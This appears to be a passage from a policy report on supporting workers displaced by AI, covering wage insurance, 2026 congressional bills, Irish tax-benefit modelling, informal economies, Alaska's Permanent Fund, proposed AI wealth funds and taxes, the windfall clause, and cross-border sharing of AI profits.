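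Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, though the effect disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments. That is a large gain compared with the $68,630 that workers slightly too young for the scheme earned on average over the same period. It came mostly from finding work sooner. The researchers found no sign that the new jobs paid less, although they had worried that people would settle for worse ones.

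They estimate that wage insurance more than paid for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits. A national scheme might not. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so they hardly affected other people's chances of finding work. If millions were eligible, some would get jobs that other unemployed people would have taken.

Part of the four-year gain could also arise because some of the younger workers were in training and had not yet seen its benefits. In a smaller study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

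Wage insurance looks well suited to older clerks, who have fewer working years left to recover the cost of a training course. However, it does not help people who cannot find another job, and the payments stop after two years even if the pay cut is permanent.

### Proving what caused the loss

Hyman's study was possible because TAA applicants with equally good cases could get different answers, which was unfair to them. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed a lot of discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. AI would make such decisions harder, since even a call centre that loses a contract may not know why.

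The Century Foundation has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to automation, with the Department of Labor keeping a list of affected occupations. Workers would still submit information about how they lost their jobs, but investigators could use the list as a starting point. The list would probably have to rely on exposure scores, which go out of date quickly and often differ from one another. It would also tend to miss people whose own work AI cannot do, such as a hairdresser whose customers lost their jobs in nearby offices.

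People who were never hired are even harder to help this way. AI may have reduced hiring of young workers in the United States, but a graduate who cannot find a first job has no former employer to name in a petition. Wage insurance could not help either, because the graduate has no previous salary on which to base the payment.

The alternative is to support people who lose income for any reason, as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends. Ordinary unemployment insurance does this for most employees, but it usually requires a work history, so it would miss the graduate too. Benefits based on household income can reach both the graduate and the hairdresser, although someone with savings or a well-paid partner may get nothing.

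Broader support costs more than a programme only for workers displaced by AI, because it also goes to people who would have lost their jobs anyway. A targeted programme might also make people more willing to accept AI. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) partly for a similar reason, to maintain public support for freer trade. But if workers must prove that AI caused their job loss, a targeted programme will do little for those who cannot.

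In July 2026 two senators, one from each party, called for more data on how AI affects work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Such data could show how many jobs AI has eliminated in an industry, which would help Congress decide how much to spend on support, but they could rarely show why a particular worker was laid off.

### Proposals in Congress in 2026

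Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 to help workers adjust to AI. They differ in whom they would help:

- **Longer unemployment benefits.** Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and cover more kinds of worker. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.
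- **A fund for workers.** Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net.
- **Tax credits for employers.** Representative Sam Liccardo's bill would reward companies for training and hiring people, as ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) reports.
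- **A revival of TAA.** Representative Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would bring the programme back and let a single worker file a petition.

Wyden's bill does not require proof that AI caused a job loss, but an AI shock concentrated in a few occupations might not trigger the full 52 weeks of benefits. If all 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants in Manning and Aguirre's study lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by about one percentage point. The rate would already have to be around 7.5% for this increase to bring it to the 8.5% trigger.

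The tax credits are the most direct help for people who have never had a job, because employers can claim them for hiring a beginner. But some of the money would go to companies that were going to hire anyway.

### How taxes and benefits spread the loss in Ireland

Ireland already supports people with low incomes, whatever the cause. *Artificial Intelligence and income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model of the country's taxes and benefits to estimate who would bear the cost of an AI shock. In its main scenario, 7% of jobs disappear, people who keep their jobs earn 2.6% more, and the return on savings and investments rises by 0.4 percentage points. The paper takes the job losses from an earlier estimate for the United States and distributes them according to each occupation's exposure to AI, so 18% of general and keyboard clerks lose their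 jobs, compared with 0.6% of building workers.

The results describe household incomes a year later, on the assumption that nobody who lost a job has found another. People in better-off households are more likely to lose work, because more of them have jobs and those jobs are more exposed:

| | Poorest tenth of households | Second-richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss before taxes and benefits change, as a share of disposable income | 1% | 6% |
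| Part absorbed by taxes and benefits | Almost all | About half |
| Average loss that remains | Close to zero | About 3% |

Low-income households that lose earnings get most of their help from benefits that rise as income falls, while high-income households are helped mainly by paying less tax as they earn less. Neither form of support requires anyone to decide whether AI caused the loss.

Income inequality still increases, even though richer households lose more on average. Suppose ten households each have an income of 100. One loses a job and falls to 40, while the other nine rise to 102.6. Their average income falls by 3.7%, although nine of the ten are better off. In the Irish model, the Gini coefficient rises in every scenario, by 0.3 to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Taxes and benefits reduce the damage but do not restore the old income of a household that lost a job.

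The government bears much of the cost when people lose work. Doorley and colleagues simulated 50 scenarios, with job losses of up to 10% and pay rises of up to 5%. In the worst scenario, the government's net revenue from income tax and social insurance, after paying benefits, falls by nearly a quarter. In the best scenario, it rises by 14%. The result depends on whether people who keep their jobs pay enough extra tax to offset the lost tax and higher benefits caused by job losses. A government may therefore have the least money for retraining when the most people need it.

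The main scenario is fairly pessimistic about jobs. Doorley and colleagues cite another estimate that only about 1% of jobs would be lost, and their model leaves out any new work that AI creates. The method sets losses in the least exposed occupation, health professionals, to zero. The survey behind the model does not fully capture the richest 1%, so it probably understates how much investors gain. The finding that taxes and benefits protect poorer households most is probably more reliable than the estimated size of any loss.

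### Countries where few workers have social insurance

Ireland can cushion a loss of income because its government has records of most people's incomes. Governments in much of the world lack this information. Almost 58% of workers worldwide had informal jobs in 2024, and in sub-Saharan Africa the share is nearly 90%, according to GIGA (2026), a German research institute. Social insurance normally relies on employers to deduct contributions from wages and to report when someone leaves. This doesn't work for street traders or day labourers, who have no payslips and no formal job to be dismissed from.

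GIGA reports that only 18% of unemployed people worldwide receive unemployment benefits, and fewer than 8% do in sub-Saharan Africa. A scheme that pays only after dismissal could exclude even some formal workers, such as Philippine call-centre agents on unpaid "floating status".

One option is to attach benefits to the person instead of the job, so that people keep their cover when they change employers or work for themselves. GIGA recommends such portable benefits, along with unemployment assistance for people without standard contracts. But many informal workers earn too little to pay into such schemes, so governments would probably have to subsidise their contributions.

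Cash transfers by mobile phone do not require recipients to have paid contributions. A government or charity can send money to a basic phone, and the recipient can collect it from a local agent without a bank account. This can quickly help people whose incomes fall, including families who receive less from relatives abroad. But the government or charity first has to decide who should receive the money, and records of informal incomes are poor. If it pays only the poorest households, an office worker who loses one of the few formal jobs may not qualify until the family's savings are gone. If it pays everyone in an area, each person gets less. In either case, people without a phone may get nothing.

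Retraining is also harder to provide. Nigeria's 3 Million Technical Talent programme aims to teach digital skills on a large scale, but GIGA notes that training in general tends to miss older, less skilled and displaced workers. An informal worker who spends a day in class loses a day's income, so even a free course may be unaffordable without a living allowance like the one TAA paid.

Better delivery of support cannot solve the shortage of money. If migrants in the United States sent home 10% less, replacing the money would cost the governments of Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador about 2% of GDP a year. At the same time, their tax revenue would fall because the affected families would spend less.

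## Sharing the returns to AI within and between countries

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance replace part of a lost wage, but they do not give anyone a share of AI's profits. If most of the income from AI goes to the owners of AI capital, a government could take part of their profits, or part of their companies, and spread the money among people who own little. Alaska has done something similar with oil for decades. In 2026, lawmakers and AI companies proposed several ways to do this with AI in the United States. None has become law, and most would leave out people in other countries.

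### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state owns and invests. The fund's investments have earned $114.5 billion since the first deposit in 1977, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The fund has paid out $51.4 billion of this and kept the rest, which made up nearly three-quarters of its $86.3 billion value in early 2026.

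Alaska law lets legislators withdraw about 5% of the Alaska Permanent Fund's average recent value each year. They divide the money between public services and an equal dividend for every eligible resident, including children. A formula based on the fund's earnings used to set the dividend, but since 2016 politicians have chosen the amount.

Alaska's dividend payments vary a lot. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill modelled partly on Alaska, lists payments of $3,284 for 2022, $1,312 for 2023, $1,702 for 2024 and $1,000 for 2025. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) puts the latest payment at $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs. More than 600,000 people were due to receive it, according to Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. The remaining $1,000 matched the 2025 dividend, which was the lowest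 ever after inflation. The dividend still matters to many households. Fortune (2025) described a mother whose family was about to receive three payments, enough to cover a $2,600 bill.

To test whether the dividend makes people work less, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found that the dividend did not change the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible explanation is that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. Berman (2018), in *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples*, found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans. The payments were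 one or two thousand dollars a year, so these results are a poor guide to what people would do if a dividend replaced most of their wages.

Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend competes with public services for money. The fund pays for 50% to 60% of the state's operations, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Paying everyone $1,000 was expected to cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education and health. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

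### What an AI fund could pay

Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because few people share a large fund. It holds about $117,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. A national fund would need about $40 trillion to match that. In general, if a fund worth F pays out a fraction y each year to n people, each person receives

payment = F · y / n

| Value of the fund | Share paid out each year | Payment to each of 340 million Americans | Payment to each of 8.2 billion people |
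|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 4% | $7 | $0.29 |
| $700 billion | 4% | $82 | $3 |
| $1 trillion | 4% | $118 | $5 |
| $7 trillion | 5% | $1,029 | $43 |

The smallest fund in the table is a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, an example from Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The largest is a 50% stake in the biggest American AI companies, which Senator Bernie Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office). A 5% stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion.

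Even the $7 trillion fund would replace only about 2% of a $50,000 salary. It would give a family of four about $4,100 a year, which is a real help to a poor household but far too little for someone who has lost a job. The fund would pay much more if AI companies' value grew several times over, which could happen if machines came to do most work.

### Public funds that own AI shares

Sanders's bill is the most detailed of these plans. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half the company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. It would lose no cash, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company as before.

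The cost would therefore fall on existing shareholders, most but not all of whom are wealthy. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American public pension plans already stand to gain from the AI boom. A teacher whose pension plan owns shares in Anthropic would lose something as a future pensioner but gain something as a citizen.

The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year, and Congress would decide how to split this between direct payments and services such as health care and housing. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. If AI companies reinvest their profits and pay no dividends, the fund could be worth trillions but have little cash to distribute.

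A company might try to escape the tax by splitting itself into small firms or moving abroad. The bill would count affiliated firms together and give companies with other businesses 90 days to separate their AI operations. It would also treat many companies that moved their headquarters abroad as American, for example if the same shareholders still held most of the shares. However, the rules on moving would exempt companies with substantial business in their new country and would not apply to companies founded abroad.

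The tax could also discourage investment. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for nothing. If it sold $1 billion of new shares to build a data centre, private shareholders would provide all the money but own only half of the data centre, so they would gain only if it was worth more than $2 billion. The company could avoid this by borrowing or by using its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost, but a young company with no profits would find that harder.

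The AI companies' own ideas are gentler and vaguer. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold shares in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It left open where the money to start the fund would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain value hand over 2.5% of their market value in shares every year. If they issued new shares to do so, the public's stake after t years would be roughly

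stake = 1 − 0.975^t

That gives 22% after ten years and half after about 27. By July 2026, Altman was reportedly floating a smaller transfer, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory".

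Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5% unemployment, it would let more people open government-backed investment accounts and let those accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. It considers basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Waiting that long has a drawback if a public wealth fund has to buy its shares, because they may be very expensive by then.

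Owning AI developers would not always give the public much of the income from AI. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* points out that a tax on AI equity helps only in some scenarios. For example, competition might push the price of AI so low that most of the gain went to the companies that use it. Unlike a fund limited to AI companies, OpenAI's broader fund would capture some of that gain.

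President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with AI companies, but no details were public as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records no action since. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

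Companies might also challenge such a law as unconstitutional. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* answers that governments may collect taxes in kind, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports noncash payment, but a tax paid in shells is a distant precedent for taking half of a company and the votes that come with it.

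### Money or a say in decisions

Sanders wants the public to have power over AI companies as well as income from them. A commission of seven people would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. The directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, even if other shareholders lost money. A cash dividend, by contrast, would leave all decisions with the existing owners.

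These two aims can conflict. Sanders says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but if the commission slowed AI development, the companies might be worth less and everyone's payment would shrink. Axios similarly points out that the stakes President Trump has discussed would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. A regulator might then hesitate to block a dangerous product that supported the fund's value.

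Critics on both the left and the right object to the government becoming a major shareholder. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that government ownership would protect the dominant companies from competitors and slow innovation. The bill tries to prevent some of this by forbidding the commission to coordinate rival companies and by ruling out bailouts.

CEPR, a left-leaning American think tank, fears that a fund would give the president more power over AI and lead to corruption. The bill would allow the president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but CEPR doubts that this protection would work, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the president can choose who runs almost every government agency. This is a serious problem for the plan, because the commission would have half the votes in every major AI company and so would be valuable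 to control.

Giving shares in AI companies directly to individuals would avoid concentrating voting power in the government. But individuals with a few shares each would have little influence, and people who needed money quickly might sell to richer investors. Alternatively, a public fund could hold non-voting shares, which would provide income but leave the companies' managers in charge.

### Taxes on AI

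A tax can raise money without making the government an owner. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in summer 2026, would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, and rise when unemployment exceeded 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

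A company would owe the token tax or the revenue tax, whichever was higher. Casar said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that this would stop companies from avoiding the tax by changing what counts as a token. At the starting rates, the token tax would be higher only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. The revenue tax would also cover some sales between affiliated companies, which would make it harder to hide income inside a group.

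A 3% tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, or about $9 per American. The taxed revenue would have to reach nearly $12 trillion a year to match the $1,029 from Sanders's fund. But Casar's programme would spend the money on jobs, so it could do more for each person it reached than an equal dividend would.

Linking the rate to unemployment brings in more money when more people need help, and nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. But the rate would also rise in an ordinary recession, and it might not rise if displaced office workers took worse jobs or stopped looking for work. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income.

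Several prominent technology figures have said they would accept a tax. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, though he said it was not in his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would pay a 10% tax on its token use. Bill Gates called for taxing tokens and robots because the current system encourages companies to replace people with machines. Amodei has also proposed raising the capital gains tax to fund a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). That tax increase would reach investors who profit from AI in any industry.

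The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* explains why a single tax on AI cannot both raise a lot of money and do much to slow automation. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on AI and cut their use of it by 2% for every 1% that a tax adds to the price. A 3% tax would reduce use by 6% and raise about $2.8 billion. A 30% tax would raise $12 billion but reduce use by 60%, including uses that help workers or patients.

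The effects also depend on what the government taxes. A tax on the computing power used for training would discourage companies from improving their models, and it would raise less revenue as training became more efficient. A token tax would fall on every use of AI, whether or not it replaced a worker, and companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

Other Democrats have proposed taxing data centres. Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax on them and changes to their tax treatment, with some of the money going to displaced workers. He asked for comments by the end of August and planned to publish a draft in the autumn, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use.

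The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, argues that such plans would complicate the tax code and could drive AI investment overseas. It also says existing taxes will raise money from data centres anyway. Taxes on buildings and computers carry the greatest risk of losing investment, because a company can put its next data centre in another country. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, since the company would owe it wherever its computers were.

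By the autumn, none of these taxes had become law, and congressional Republicans had said little about them, according to an expert quoted in Leddy's *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. In the long run, governments may need new taxes whether or not they want to restrain AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study how public finances change as labour's share of income falls. Consumption taxes could replace some of the lost revenue from wage taxes as long as people still did most of the spending. If AI systems used a growing share of economic output, governments would have to tax those systems too.

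### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to give away part of any extremely large profits it makes. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that companies sign while such profits are still unlikely, when the promise costs them little. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, so unlike money from the American funds, it could go to people in any country.

According to *Democratising AI* (2023), a company's promise to share its profits would take effect once they reached a substantial share of the world's economic output. Suppose a company promised to give away half of its annual profits above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away half of the $800 billion above that threshold, which is $400 billion, or about $49 for every person in the world. It would give nothing if it earned $500 billion,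 which is far more than almost any company has ever earned in a year.

A binding promise to give away part of the profits from AI might also make its development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to build transformative AI, each tempted to neglect safety to win. If the winner must give away part of its profits, companies gain less from winning and so have less reason to take risks to get there first. In the model, companies often benefit from joining such an agreement, partly because they all want the others to be careful.

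The clause would be easy to weaken. A company could keep its profits below the threshold by reinvesting them, or earn them through an affiliate that had not signed. It could also give the money to causes that helped its own business. Courts might enforce the contract, but a company earning more than 1% of world output could spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying. The clause remains a proposal, and the ideas that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 centre on public funds and taxes instead.

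### When the profits are in another country

Sanders's bill justifies public ownership by saying that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs and computer code. By that reasoning, a Kenyan novelist or an Indian programmer has as good a claim to the profits as an American one. But the bill would pay only the American public. It has to become law in the United States, where voters have more reason to support payments to themselves than to people abroad.

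An American tax on AI could even take money from poorer countries. If the tax applied to exports and companies raised their prices to cover it, a shopkeeper in Nairobi would pay more for AI while the revenue created jobs in Ohio.

A country can usually tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office, but an AI company can sell to customers there without one. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan, negotiated through the OECD, to let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. The plan, which has not come into force, would reassign a quarter of the profits above 10% of revenue. If an AI company made a profit of $30 billion on revenue of $100 billion, $5 billion would be reassigned. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $50 million of that, and would receive $12.5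 million at a tax rate of 25%.

Such a rule could miss the countries that lose the most. If a bank in Chicago replaces its Manila call centre with an American company's AI, the customer and the seller are both in the United States, so the Philippine government would have no sale to tax. UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, due in 2027, that is meant to cover services sold across borders. The United States withdrew from the talks in 2025.

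Direct transfers do not depend on where companies sell AI. If the $40 billion a year from a $1 trillion fund went only to the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries, each would receive about $57 a year, instead of the $5 they would get if it were shared among everyone in the world. The same money could instead give 40 million people each year a one-time grant of $1,000, the amount GiveDirectly gave people in rural Rwanda. But transfers will last only if voters in the countries that pay keep supporting them, and those voters may have lost work to AI themselves.

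Governments can also buy AI shares on the open market. This works best for countries that are already rich. To pay each citizen $100 a year at a 4% payout, a fund needs $2,500 per person, more than twice the average annual income in a low-income country. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's AI chips, is better placed than most. Its economy grew by 8.76% in 2025, and its president announced plans for a sovereign wealth fund that May. But by July 2026 the government had not decided how to finance the fund or whether citizens would receive anything (Prochazka, 2026, *Taiwan’s proposed sovereign wealth fund should give every citizen a share*). Britain set up a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI companies, but its main purpose is to reduce dependence on foreign AI.

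Proposals from UN bodies focus much more on access to AI than on ownership. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report, calls for investment in computing and for international cooperation on standards, safety and open models. In July 2026 a UN panel proposed a shared framework for responsible AI development and warned that AI's uneven spread could worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

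In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. That is about 0.5% of the nearly $600 billion that the Congressional Research Service expected AI-related investment in the United States to reach in 2026.

Shared computing could still achieve a lot with modest sums. A group of African universities could use a common data centre to adapt an open model to Zulu or Yoruba, and clinics across the region could then run it without paying a licence fee. This would help nurses and patients, but it would not replace the lost wages of a call-centre agent in Manila or the lost remittances of a family in Honduras.
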